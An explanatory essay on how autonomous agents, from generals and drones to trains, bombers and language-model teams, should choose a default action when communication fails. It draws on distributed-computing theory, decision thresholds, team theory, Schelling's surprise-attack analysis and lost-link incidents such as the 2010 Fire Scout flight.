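# How autonomous agents should act when communication fails and agreement cannot be confirmed

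## The problem of acting when no confirmation comes

An agent here is anything that can decide and act on its own, such as a military commander, a drone, a server in a data centre or an AI program. Agents that work at a distance rely on messages to agree on what to do and when. Sometimes an agent has to act after the messages have stopped, when it cannot find out whether the others have agreed to the plan, received the order or changed their minds. Armies faced this problem long before radio, and engineers faced it again when they began to network computers.

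The American attack on Trenton, New Jersey, in December 1776 is an early and well-recorded case. George Washington planned to cross the Delaware River from Pennsylvania on Christmas night and attack the Hessians, German troops in British service, who held the town. Colonel John Cadwalader was to support him by crossing farther down the river with more than a thousand Philadelphia militia. An account from Cadwalader's column, published by the State of New Jersey, describes a plan for simultaneous surprise attacks, by Washington at Trenton and by the other column on the enemy posts of Black Horse and Mount Holly. Price (2022) recounts in *The Significance of John Cadwalader* that the ice was worse at Cadwalader's crossing and his column could not get over. Miles of river and a storm of hail and snow separated the two forces. Washington had 2,400 soldiers instead of the planned 5,000, and no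 reserves, according to the National Museum of the United States Army's *Crossing the Delaware*. He later wrote that he could not have retreated without being discovered, and so "determined to push on at all Events."

Washington took Trenton and went back to Pennsylvania the same evening. He explained to the president of Congress that without the missing columns his force was too small to stay. On 27 December Cadwalader's men, cheered by the victory and upset at having missed it, pressed him to try the river again. This time they got across, but Washington's army had already left, so within two days each force had been on the enemy's side of the river without the other. Cadwalader's dispatch reached headquarters just before a council of war, where the news was unexpected, according to the Princeton Battlefield Society's *Days 3 and 4*.

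Computer scientists study a simplified form of this situation called the coordinated attack problem. In the version in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, two divisions camp on hilltops with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone is defeated. Their generals can communicate only by sending a messenger, who may get lost or be captured. However many acknowledgements the messenger carries, the generals can never both be certain that they will attack together. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, call this the first problem proved unsolvable in distributed computing, the study of separate computers that work by exchanging messages. Randomized methods reduce the risk but don't remove it. After R rounds of messages, the best of them still leaves a worst-case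 probability of 1/R that the two sides disagree, or one in a hundred after a hundred rounds.

Some default is therefore unavoidable. When the last message has gone out and no reply has come, the agent will do something, even if it only waits. The silence default is the action that a designer or commander chooses in advance for this case. If they don't choose one, the default is whatever the software or the lieutenant on the spot happens to do.

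### Why silence is hard to read

Silence means the absence of a message that the agent expected, whatever the cause. If a lookout never reports at night, nobody learns anything from not receiving a report then.

When an expected message does not arrive, the agent cannot tell why from the silence alone. Its partner may have crashed or been destroyed by an enemy, the link may be broken, or the reply may be late. An opponent may be jamming the channel with radio noise. The partner may also be keeping radio silence to hide its position, in which case the silence is a sign that the plan is going well. If the agent knew the cause, it would often know what to do. In a joint attack, for example, it would call off the attack if its partner were out of action, wait a little if the reply were late, and go ahead if the partner were keeping radio silence.

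On the night of 24 July 2025, the satellite network Starlink, which Ukrainian forces use at the front, failed for about two and a half hours. *Starlink back online overnight* (Protz, 2025) reported, citing a company statement, that the cause was an internal software failure. A drone crew that lost its connection could as easily have suspected jamming or a damaged terminal. Ukrainian drone units followed different defaults when communication failed. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that combat missions went ahead without a video feed, according to Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications*. Another drone commander, whom Polskie Radio cited without naming, said that his unit had postponed several missions.

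In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson consider a network that delivers every message correctly but sets no limit on how long delivery or computation may take. In such a network, no process (a running program) can tell whether another has stopped for good or is only very slow. The paper proves that if even one process may stop without warning, no deterministic protocol (a fixed set of rules that leaves nothing to chance) can guarantee a decision. Engineers usually work around this with a timer, and the agent treats its partner as dead when the timer runs out. The timer assumes a maximum delay, so if the real delay is longer, the agent treats a working partner as dead.

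Deliberate silence can carry information under some conditions. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (Nataf, Goren and Moses, 2022) studies networks in which all agents share a clock and every message arrives within a known time. A sender and receiver in such a network can agree beforehand that no message means, say, "all clear". But if the sender may have crashed, the receiver learns only that either the sender has failed or all is clear. An earlier paper, *Silence* (2018), solves this with a "silent choir", in which more senders stay silent than can have failed. Suppose a commander posts three scouts with orders to call only if they see the enemy, and knows that at most two can have been lost. If nobody calls, he can conclude that at least one scout is alive and has seen nothing. This reasoning holds only while the radios work. If a jammer blocks all three, he will draw the same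 conclusion, and it may be false.

Teams of AI programs built on language models have the same problem. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares them with computer networks: each agent keeps its own record of the task, sees only part of what the team is doing, and may stall. A waiting teammate cannot tell a stalled agent from one that is still busy with a long job. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that a message in such teams can also arrive in readable form but carry content that is incomplete, out of date or corrupt. An agent that treats any reply as confirmation therefore still cannot be sure that the reply's content is reliable.

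### Two mistakes

An agent that receives no confirmation can make two kinds of mistake. Lone action is acting when the others do not, or acting on an order that no longer stands. Missed coordination is holding back when the others acted or when action was needed. In the two generals problem, the two mistakes usually occur together, because one general attacks alone while the other stays in camp. If both stay in camp, neither is defeated, but the enemy keeps the valley, and if the attack was necessary, both generals' inaction is missed coordination.

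Both terms describe a mismatch between agents, and either kind can end well. Washington's attack on Trenton was lone action when judged against his own plan. It won the battle but, by his own account, lost him the chance to drive the enemy from all the posts below the town. Cadwalader's crossing on the 27th was also lone action, and the dispatch he sent from the far bank led Washington to bring the army over again for the campaign that ended in victory at Princeton a week later. A default should be judged over all the occasions when it might apply, so one lucky success is poor evidence for it.

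Measures against one mistake tend to make the other more likely. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, describe this problem in nuclear command, where it is called the "always-never dilemma". Political leaders wanted the weapons always to be available, even after a surprise attack, and never to go off by accident or without authority. Many measures that served one goal put the other at risk. If a commander may not fire when communication is lost, a broken cable cannot lead him to fire, but an enemy can disarm him by cutting it. If he may fire, the enemy gains nothing by cutting the cable, but an ordinary fault becomes dangerous. A planner could weigh the two mistakes against each other with good estimates of how often each would happen and how much harm it would do, but no such estimates exist for nuclear war.

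### Joint and exclusive actions

A joint action succeeds only if several agents take it together. Examples include the attack from the hilltops and database transaction commit, which is the leading example Fischer and colleagues use. In transaction commit, the machines that handled parts of a transaction must all install the result or all discard it. If one machine records that money has left an account and another drops the matching deposit, the money is lost.

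An exclusive action is one that exactly one agent should take and that causes harm if two take it. Two AI programs that edit the same file at once, for example, may overwrite each other's work. Supreme command is also exclusive. Feaver and Geers consider a scheme that would pass control of American nuclear forces down a line of officials as each dropped out of contact. They warn of "multiple presidents" if links to some of those officials came back and failed again during the crisis.

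The same guess about a silent partner leads to opposite conclusions for joint and exclusive actions. If an agent guesses that its partner is alive and keeping to the plan, it should go ahead with a joint action, since the partner will be there, but stay out of an exclusive job that belongs to the partner. If it guesses that the partner is gone, it should not attempt the joint action, which would fail with only one agent, but someone should take over the partner's exclusive job.

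An agent that already holds an exclusive job cannot safely carry on either. The others have heard nothing from it and may have appointed a successor, which would leave two agents in charge at once, a state engineers call split brain. Following the last instruction received may be sound for a column marching to a rendezvous, but ruinous for a server that writes to a shared disk.

Waiting can leave both exclusive jobs and joint actions undone. If every candidate for an exclusive job holds back, nobody does it. For joint actions, Fischer and colleagues note that the commit protocols of their day for networks without limits on delay all seemed to have a "window of vulnerability", an interval in which one slow or unreachable machine could leave all the others waiting indefinitely. Their theorem implies that every commit protocol for such networks has one.

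### Actions that cannot be undone

The harm a mistake does depends on whether the agent can reverse it. A drone that has turned for home can fly out again the next night, and a server can record a payment provisionally and cancel it once it hears from the others. In such cases, the agent can act on its best guess during the silence and repair the damage when the link returns. But an agent cannot take back a weapon it has fired. Under predelegation, a superior grants authority in advance for use when contact fails. Feaver and Geers see an advantage in this arrangement because a president could resume control as soon as communications came back, but they add that this would be difficult in a fast-moving crisis. Resuming control would also not undo any detonations that had already happened.

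Inaction can also be irreversible. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum define the generals' problem as coordinating an action within a bounded time, so a general who waits past a dawn deadline for certainty has in effect decided against attacking. Feaver and Geers think the case for predelegation is much stronger for nuclear air-defence missiles than for offensive weapons, partly because the defender has only moments in which to use them. Their other reason is that an unauthorised defensive shot would explode mainly in American and Canadian airspace, while an offensive one would land on enemy territory and greatly raise the pressure to escalate.

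Sometimes an agent has no reversible choice left. By four in the morning, when his men were ready to march on Trenton, Washington could either advance without support or retreat across the river, with the enemy likely to discover and harass him on the way. Waiting an hour for news would have brought daylight closer and made both options worse.

### Five answers

Game theorists and decision theorists would have the agent estimate how likely the others are to act and choose the course with the lower expected loss, although *A computer scientist looks at game theory* acknowledges that in the generals' case these probabilities are often hard to determine. Safety engineers and most makers of civilian drones prefer an agent that stops, holds its position or returns when it loses contact, on the fail-safe principle that a failure should lead to the less harmful state. Armies that practise mission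 command, in which superiors state the aim and subordinates decide how to reach it, expect a unit that is out of contact to keep pursuing that aim. Naval captains similarly sailed for centuries with orders covering the months when nobody could reach them. Nuclear planners of the Cold War held that forces cut off from their leaders must still be able to retaliate, so that an enemy could not win by destroying the leadership. In 1957 President Eisenhower authorised American commanders to use nuclear weapons in some circumstances in which there was no time for a presidential decision. Engineers who build distributed databases favour leases, which let an agent act only until a set time unless someone renews them, so an agent that hears nothing loses its permission when the lease ends.

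## Weighing acting alone against failing to act together

According to decision theory, whether an agent should act when communication fails depends on how likely action is to be right and how much harm would result from acting wrongly or wrongly holding back. No default is therefore right in itself. The same radio fault may justify action by a lifeboat crew and inaction by a missile crew.

### The threshold

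Call the harm from wrong lone action H, the loss from missed coordination M, and the probability that action is right p. For a joint action, p is the probability that the others will act too. For an exclusive action, it is the probability that nobody else is doing the job. An agent that acts makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss (the average over many such occasions) is (1 − p) × H. An agent that holds back makes a mistake with probability p, so its expected loss is p × M. Acting has the lower expected loss when (1 − p) × H is less than p × M, which rearranges to:

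p > H / (H + M)

If H and M are equal, the threshold is one half, and the agent should act whenever action is more likely to be right than wrong. If H is 99 and M is 1, it should act only if it is more than 99 per cent sure that action is right. At 90 per cent, the expected harm is 9.9 from acting and 0.9 from holding back, so the agent should hold back even though action is probably right. If H is 1 and M is 99, it should act whenever it is more than 1 per cent sure. Only the ratio of H to M matters, so a planner needs to judge how many times worse one mistake is than the other, but not the harm from either in lives or money.

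Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, gives an equivalent rule for a government that fears a surprise attack and is thinking of striking first. It should strike only if the odds of an enemy attack, p / (1 − p), exceed the loss from wrongly attacking divided by the loss from wrongly failing to attack.

A default applies to every silence an agent may encounter, so the relevant p is the average over all of them. If a unit's radio fails mostly in bad weather, when the other units stay in camp, a standing order to attack after any silence will do badly, even if it would have worked well on the clear morning the planner had in mind.

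### Estimating the odds from silence

An agent can use Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, to work out the probability that an attack caused a silence. This is the share of all silences caused by attacks.

Suppose the chance of a real attack in a given hour is one in a million, an attack would certainly silence a post's channel to headquarters, and the channel fails by accident one hour in a thousand. In a billion hours there would be about 1,000 attacks and a million accidental silences, so attacks would cause about 0.1 per cent of the silences.

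If the post has two channels that fail independently, both fail by accident in one hour in a million, or 1,000 of the billion hours. Attacks also silence both channels 1,000 times, so attacks cause about 50 per cent of double silences. But two channels often share a power supply, a cable duct or a piece of software. If a tenth of the accidental failures disable both channels, there are about 100,000 hours of accidental double silence, and the probability of attack falls to about 1 per cent. Adding a third channel that the same common-cause failure also disables would leave the probability at about 1 per cent. A truly independent third channel, which also fails by accident in one hour in a thousand, would cut the accidental silences to about 100 hours and raise the probability to about 91 per cent.

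The result depends just as much on how likely an attack was before the silence began. In a crisis, the chance of an attack in a given hour might be one in a thousand.

| What has gone silent | Attack chance beforehand: one in a million | Attack chance beforehand: one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.1% | 50% |
| Two channels, independent faults | 50% | 99.9% |
| Two channels, a tenth of faults shared | 1% | 91% |

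An agent with a threshold of 99 per cent would act in only one of these six cases, the crisis with two independent channels. With a threshold of 50 per cent, it would also act in the crisis with the shared-fault pair, and two other cases would fall close to the threshold.

*Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* applies the same reasoning to the American nuclear warning system, whose radars and satellites can miss a real attack or report a false one. In that paper, probability means a degree of belief, since nobody can count how often such attacks occur. Rates of accidental failure are also a poor guide if an enemy can choose when the channel fails.

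### Waiting and smaller steps

The threshold formula assumes that the agent must choose at once, but often it can wait. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* studies an intelligence analyst who has seen some signs of a coming attack and must either alert her superior or wait until she knows more. Her choice depends partly on how fast she thinks the crisis is moving.

Suppose H and M are both 100 and p is one half. Acting and holding back then each have an expected loss of 50. If waiting an hour will settle the question, and the delay causes a loss of 10 when action turns out to be right, waiting has an expected loss of only 5. If news has only an even chance of arriving within the hour, regardless of whether action is right, the expected loss is 30, which is still better than choosing now. As the loss from delay approaches M, waiting becomes the same as holding back, as it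 does for a general with a dawn deadline.

Continued silence is also evidence of an attack. Suppose engineers repair nine out of ten remaining accidental failures each hour, while an attack keeps the channels dead. In the example of two channels with some shared faults, the probability of attack starts at about 1 per cent, then rises to about 9 per cent after another hour of silence and about 50 per cent after two. A default rule can therefore change as the silence lengthens.

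An agent loses less by waiting if it can survive being wrong. *Air Force* magazine made this point about nuclear forces when it introduced Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* in 1960. The magazine called for forces that did not have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when the warning lights flashed, and above all for a force that could survive an attack. Such a force has a smaller M because its commander can still respond after learning what happened.

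An agent may also be able to take a smaller, reversible step. With H and M still at 100, a column could march to its starting line and stop there. The loss is 5 if the attack turns out to be off. If the attack is on, the column arrives late and the loss is 40 rather than 100. Marching to the line then has the lowest expected loss whenever p is between about 8 and 70 per cent. Without this option, the column would do best to attack when p is above 50 per cent and stay in camp when it is below. The calculation leaves out the possibility that an opponent will mistake the march for the start of the attack.

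### Choosing the rules together

In a joint action, p depends on what the partner does when it hears nothing, although the threshold calculation takes p as given. A planner may be able to set the partner's default too.

Suppose one general can see whether conditions favour an attack, which they do nine days in ten, and sends a messenger to tell the other. The messenger is lost one time in ten. If the second general attacks only when told to, the first attacks alone whenever the messenger is lost on a good day, which is 9 per cent of days. If the second general attacks unless told not to, he attacks alone only when the messenger is lost on a bad day, which is 1 per cent of days. With the same messenger, the second rule is better unless a lone attack on a bad day is at least nine times as harmful as one on a good day.

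The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed a general theory of such problems, beginning with Marschak's *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955). Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as decision-makers who share interests and beliefs but control different decisions, possibly using different information. Arrow's *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* (1982) describes the team's problem as choosing in advance a rule for each member that determines the member's action from what the member will know, so that the rules together give the best expected result.

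In *Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis*, Detwarasiti and Shachter (2005) retell Marschak and Radner's example of a shipyard with a new dock and an older, less efficient one. Two managers each receive a private offer for a ship, and each must accept or refuse without knowing the other's price. If both accept, the yard may need the old dock, so whether a manager should accept a middling price depends on the rule the other manager follows. Detwarasiti and Shachter treat the team as one person who makes both decisions but, when making each one, cannot recall what he learned for the other.

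In Arrow's own example, several managers each control one resource and know only how much of it they have. Making one unit of a joint product takes one unit of every resource, so anything a manager contributes beyond the smallest contribution is wasted. Each manager can instead put the resource to a separate, less valuable use. Arrow proves that under the best rules, every manager contributes everything up to the same cap and puts the rest to separate use.

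If two managers' supplies are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units, and a unit used separately is worth a quarter of a unit of the joint product, Arrow's formula caps what each manager commits to the joint product at 50 units. The average result is then worth about 35.4 units of the joint product, compared with 41.7 if the managers could see each other's supplies and 25 if they gave up on the joint product.

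If each manager reasoned alone, he would contribute one more unit as long as the chance of the other matching it was better than a quarter. Both would end up with a cap of 75 and an average result of 34.4. Neither could do better by changing only his own rule, yet both would gain by moving to 50 together. Varaiya (1972), in *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems*, calls rules that no member can improve alone "person-by-person satisfactory". Under certain smoothness conditions, such rules are also the best for the team, but those conditions fail here. In the generals' problem, "both stay in camp" is a pair of such rules because neither general gains by marching out alone. "Both attack" is another. To switch from one pair to the other, the generals have to change their rules together before they lose contact.

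An agent that is cut off can go wrong by acting on even an accurate guess about the ideal action. Moeller and Krishnamachari (2026), in *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions*, analyse agents that draw on a shared resource, each seeing only its own need. Suppose there are two agents, and the penalty for crowding the resource is as steep as the cost of each agent's own use. When one agent's need changes, its best estimate of what it would do with full knowledge is to adjust by two-thirds of the change. Under the best pair of rules, however, each agent adjusts by only half. Adjusting by two-thirds would be right only if the other agent saw the change and made room for it, which it cannot do if it has heard nothing.

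Moeller and Krishnamachari also ask whether an agent should rely on an old picture of the whole situation or a fresh view of its own part. In their simplest case, two sensors measure independent signals and the aim is to know the current average. One fresh reading is more useful than both old readings once these are older than about 0.35 of the "coherence time", a measure of how long the signals stay predictable. The threshold changes when agents' actions affect one another. For the pair sharing a resource, it is about 0.14 of a coherence time, but it rises to about 0.88 if the crowding penalty is ten times as steep. When actions are closely linked, it can therefore be better to keep using a shared picture well after it has begun to go out of date. An agent that can use both kinds of information will do at least as well as with either alone. The model assumes that the agents' actions do not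 change the environment, so it doesn't cover an enemy who reacts.

Team theory has a stricter requirement, which Varaiya calls "crucial", that all members share the same probabilities. The theory cannot represent two commanders who disagree about how likely an attack is. Varaiya also judged that finding the best rules took considerably more computation for a team than for a single decision-maker, and he suggested this might be one reason the theory had so few applications.

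### When each side's default changes the other's odds

Opponents cannot write their rules together, but their defaults still affect each other. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), a paper for the research institute RAND, gives the example of a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may do so because he fears that the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same. The paper examines whether such fears can reinforce each other until two rational players attack, though neither began with enough reason to.

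Schelling's answer in *The Strategy of Conflict* is more limited than the story suggests. He gives each player a basic probability of attacking "irrationally", through error or malice, and both players know both figures. Peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being surprised −0.5. A player therefore loses 0.5 by wrongly attacking or by wrongly holding back, and does better to attack only if the other's chance of attacking is above one half. If each player has a 20 per cent chance of attacking irrationally, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4. Both hold back, and thinking further about each other's fears changes nothing. If one player's chance is 80 per cent, the other does better to strike first. The more dangerous player would still rather hold back, but he can foresee the strike and attacks as well. Both players attack if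 either basic probability is high enough, and otherwise neither chooses to, so the fears do not build up gradually.

A spiral appears once the players respond by degrees. Schelling considers warning systems that sometimes mistake a seagull for a plane or a plane for a seagull. A government that demands less evidence before it retaliates will miss fewer real attacks but launch more mistaken ones. When the danger of attack rises, a government will usually make its system more sensitive, which raises the chance that it will attack by mistake. The other side then faces a greater danger and has the same reason to adjust its own system. Depending on the figures, the adjustments may settle down or keep growing.

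A rule that treats silence as a sign of attack works as such a warning system. If one side waits less time before acting on a dead channel, the other side's p rises, which gives that side a reason to shorten its own wait. Both would be better off with less sensitive systems. Schelling calculates that if the two sides are equally likely to attack deliberately and must have identical systems, they would do best with none, provided that peace remains the better choice for both without them. But such an agreement is hard to check because it depends on how long each government would wait to be sure.

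Schelling therefore looks for changes that the other side can see. In one of his cases, a player attacks only because he might surprise his opponent. If he visibly gave up the ability to do so, he would have no reason to attack, his opponent would know it, and both would keep the peace. Schelling compares this to two distrustful partners who each put a padlock on the same vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

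The same reasoning applies to agents on the same side. Two armed watchmen patrol one building in the dark, and each may meet a burglar or the other watchman. Both would be safer if they could agree to be a little slower to shoot.

### Unknown odds and extreme costs

For the actions that matter most, p is often unknown. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* acknowledges that the evidence behind such estimates may be so thin that the figures are "fuzzy", and leaves open how much this should matter when the decision could start a nuclear war by accident. Precise numbers can also mislead. In the example of two silent channels, the result was 50 per cent if faults were independent and 1 per cent if a tenth of them were shared. A display that showed only the 50 per cent would hide the assumption that faults were independent.

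A planner often doesn't need an exact value for p, only which side of the threshold it falls on. If H is 99 and M is 1, the agent should hold back whether p is 1 or 50 per cent. A planner can also account for doubt about the assumptions. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that the channels' faults are independent, which makes p 50 per cent after a double silence, and that a tenth of them are shared, which makes it 1 per cent. The combined probability of attack is then about 2 per cent, far below the midpoint, because a double silence is evidence that the channels share a fault. Leaving p out doesn't avoid the problem, since how well any default does still depends on the real odds.

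Extreme values of M or H cause a different problem. If M is a million times H, the threshold is about one in a million. In the example, that is the chance of an attack in an ordinary hour, so the agent would be on the verge of acting while every channel still worked. If H instead grows without limit, the threshold approaches certainty and no evidence will be enough. Either way, the result depends almost entirely on a guess about the size of a disaster that nobody has seen.

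*Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* tries to estimate such losses more rigorously. It supports a likelihood ratio test, in which a government responds only if the warning signal is sufficiently more probable under an attack than without one. Researchers have often described war deaths with a power law, a curve on which enormous wars are rare but not negligible. This curve cannot supply the starting probabilities if the area under it is infinite, since probabilities must add up to one. The paper finds that deaths in historical wars follow curves without this defect. Even so, at the scale of nuclear war, larger losses pose a greater risk despite being less probable, because the number of deaths rises faster than the probability falls.

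Another approach is to set aside the odds and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The agent holds back if H is greater than M and acts if M is greater than H. This rule needs no estimate of p, so it protects against errors in that estimate, but it also ignores good evidence about the odds. If H is 99, M is 98 and p is 99 per cent, an agent following the rule holds back, with an expected loss of about 97, although the expected loss from acting is about 1.

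A planner who knows only a range for p can combine the two methods by comparing the highest expected loss of each choice within that range. If H and M are both 100 and p is between 1 and 50 per cent, the expected loss could be as high as 99 for acting but at most 50 for holding back, so the agent should hold back. Worst cases are easy to compare for a survey drone, which may crash into a crowd if it flies on but loses only a day's work if it lands. Comparing them helps much less when a missile commander could start a nuclear war by firing and lose his country's means of defence by waiting.

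## The case for stopping, holding or returning

People who favour stopping argue that an agent loses some of its authority when it loses contact with its superior. An order rests on what the superior knew when giving it, and the superior can cancel it while contact lasts. Once contact fails, the agent cannot learn whether the order still stands, so it no longer has permission to do anything its superior might by now forbid, however confident it is. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a survey of how states keep nuclear weapons secure, describes American officials' fear in the early 1960s that a local commander under pressure would persuade himself that Washington would let him use the bomb if it only knew how bad things were. Even if he judged his own front correctly, he might be wrong about what Washington would order.

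They also argue that people can usually repair the results of inaction. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to force it to the surface. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had started and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at an American aircraft carrier. He could do so only if the three senior officers on board agreed, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. The submarine eventually surfaced and went home. The rule on B-59 covered consent among officers rather than silence from headquarters, but it prevented the launch because one officer withheld his consent.

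Supporters of this position think that H, the harm from wrongly acting, is usually much larger than M, the loss from wrongly holding back. Finding an action that actually does less harm is hard, and engineers have solved this problem differently for drones, trains and bombers.

### How a drone responds to a lost link

*Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, part of the manual for the open-source drone autopilot PX4, describes a sequence in which the autopilot first measures the time since it last received a command from the pilot's controller. Until a set timeout expires, the drone keeps flying on the last stick position, so the manual advises a short timeout. At 15 metres a second, a drone travels 15 metres during a one-second timeout and 150 metres during a ten-second one. A separate timer monitors the data connection to the operator's ground station.

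When either timer runs out, the drone by default holds for a set number of seconds. A multicopter hovers, and a fixed-wing aircraft circles. The pause gives the operator time to intervene and the link time to recover. The manual suggests a longer pause for long-range flights, so that a brief dropout doesn't send the drone home.

If the link does not recover, the drone takes an action that the operator chose before take-off. From least to most severe, the options are to keep holding, return, land where it is, stop its motors, or terminate the flight, which switches off all the flight controllers and can release a parachute. If the operator has chosen a return for loss of the controller and a landing for loss of the ground station, a drone that loses both will land, because landing is the more severe action.

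A returning drone usually climbs first to clear obstacles on the way, as PX4's *Return Mode* explains. An older edition of the manual gives a default height of 60 metres, and a drone already above that stays at its current height. On arrival, a multicopter lands by default, while a fixed-wing aircraft descends and circles, according to PX4's *Return Mode (Generic Vehicle)*.

The designer must also decide what happens if the link comes back during the return. On the forum of ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, a user named Ian described two timers in the manual for planes, one of 1.5 seconds and one of 20 seconds. Once the longer timer runs out, the plane heads home and keeps going even if the signal returns, unless the pilot deliberately takes control. Ian found this odd, but a plane that resumed its mission whenever a weak link briefly recovered might turn back and forth until its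 battery ran out.

### How a train responds to a silent radio

Stopping suits trains well, because a stopped train is normally harmless and the signalling system keeps other trains away from it. Under the European Train Control System, a trackside computer called the Radio Block Centre sends each train permission by radio to run as far as a given point. The train's own computer brakes if the train would otherwise pass that point, even if its radio has failed. But if a landslide blocks the line before that point, the centre has no way to tell a train without radio that its permission has been withdrawn.

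A timer limits this danger. The European Union Agency for Railways' *T_NVCONTACT* defines it as the maximum time without a safe message from the centre before the train reacts. Each country chooses the timer's length and the reaction, which can be the service brake, an emergency stop or nothing. These settings, called national values, remain valid until the train receives new ones, often at a national border (European Union Agency for Railways, 2023). The train's response is therefore already set when the radio fails, and the same failure can stop it in one country but not in the next.

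At 200 kilometres an hour, a train travels about 1.1 kilometres before a 20-second timer expires and 3.3 kilometres before a 60-second one does. The shorter timer reduces how far a train travels on an outdated permission, but it also stops more trains because of harmless gaps in radio coverage. A country with patchy coverage has a reason to choose a longer timer.

A missing message from a balise, a beacon fixed to the track, can also make a train brake. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Degraded situations (DEG)*, a set of rules for drivers, describes how people then take over. When a train's display shows a trackside malfunction, for example, the driver tells the signaller, and the track operator decides whether the fault affects safety. It is easy to recover from a stop when people who can see more of the network are available to restart the train.

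### How bombers waited for a positive order

In the late 1950s the US Strategic Air Command, which ran the country's long-range bombers, adopted a procedure first known as "fail-safe" and later as "positive control". Bombers on the ground were easy targets, so commanders wanted to launch them on warning, before anyone could be sure an attack was under way. Each crew would fly towards its target to a set point outside enemy territory, then turn back unless it had received a coded order to attack by then.

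The alternative was to send the bombers all the way and recall them if the warning proved false. Suppose each of 100 bombers has an independent 5 per cent chance of a dead radio. Under a recall rule, about five crews would fly on to their targets in a false alarm, and the chance that at least one would is 99.4 per cent. Under positive control, where crews turn back unless ordered to attack, a dead radio never causes an attack. In a real war, about five crews would turn back when they should have attacked, so positive control gives up about a twentieth of the force to avoid a near-certain accidental nuclear strike in every false alarm.

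This calculation assumes that radios fail one at a time, but a nuclear war could silence many at once. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* predicts that nuclear explosions would disrupt some command systems for minutes to hours. Bombers cannot circle for hours without more fuel, so positive control works only if the order has a good chance of getting through. The department keeps a command aircraft ready to launch within minutes in case an attack destroys the fixed command centres, and other aircraft can relay the president's orders to bombers.

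Since silence can no longer start an attack, a false order becomes a greater danger. *Nuclear Command and Control* gives a simplified example in which an order is a three-digit number, even for an attack on Russia and odd for an attack on China. A genuine order leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 337. An enemy who knows the scheme but not the secret remainder has a 1 in 337 chance of forging an order. But if he intercepts the genuine order 012, he can add 337 and send 349, which passes the check and redirects the attack from Russia to China. A crew waiting for an order therefore needs a code that prevents an enemy from altering a genuine order as well as forging a new one.

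Positive control also relied on crews to obey the rule. On a German airfield, American inspectors found a nuclear-armed plane with a German pilot in the cockpit and one 18-year-old American sentry standing guard. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to take off without permission, and one of the inspectors told him to shoot the bomb instead. President Kennedy later ordered technical controls on the 7,000 or so American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands. A code lock keeps a weapon unusable until someone enters the right code, so a crew that hears nothing cannot use it even if it wants to.

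### The Fire Scout that did not turn back

Fallback software can fail when an agent needs it. On 2 August 2010 the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, a 3,150-pound uncrewed helicopter, from its air station at Patuxent River, Maryland. Operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off, FlightGlobal (2010) reported. The software should have flown the helicopter back to base, but the helicopter veered north-west. It flew about 23 miles at 2,000 feet and entered the outer ring of restricted airspace around Washington, according to Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace*. A Navy spokesman said the helicopter was about 40 miles from the city, according to NBC4 Washington's *Rogue Navy Aircraft Entered Restricted Air Space*. The operators moved to another ground control station, restored the link and landed the helicopter at a nearby airfield.

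The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that let the helicopter depart from its programmed procedures. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), drawing on a report in *Aviation Week*, gives a more specific but less certain explanation. A command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link routine, and it abandoned the routine and flew on. If so, the badly timed command left it with neither a pilot nor a fallback. A rule like ArduPilot's, under which regaining the signal doesn't by itself cancel the return, guards against a similar problem, but only once the return has begun.

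SpaceWar's *Fire Scout UAV Performs Lost Comms Autonomous Recovery And Shutdown* describes a successful recovery of this kind years earlier, during the Navy test programme that began in 2002. But a test in which the link fails cleanly doesn't show what happens when a stray command arrives halfway through the switch. Repeating the test also gives only limited assurance, because a routine that fails one time in ten has about a 4 per cent chance of passing 30 tests in a row.

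Safeguards that did not depend on the faulty routine limited the harm. The helicopter's transponder, which identifies it on radar, signalled to air traffic controllers that the aircraft had lost communication. Navy controllers stayed in touch with the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, and had a second control station available. Nobody reported a conflict with crewed aircraft. The Register describes another case, in which an MQ-9 Reaper drone over Afghanistan failed to follow its lost-link procedure and an American fighter shot it down before it could cross the border.

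A fallback can also run correctly on outdated instructions. A US Department of Defense accident report describes an MQ-9 whose crew took over from another control station for the landing. The new crew tried to send the aircraft an updated emergency route, but the transfer failed. Interference from another MQ-9 on the ground then cut off the data coming down from the aircraft. About a minute later the crew followed emergency procedure and switched off their own signal to make the aircraft begin its emergency route, without knowing which route it would fly. It flew the old one, because that was the last it had received.

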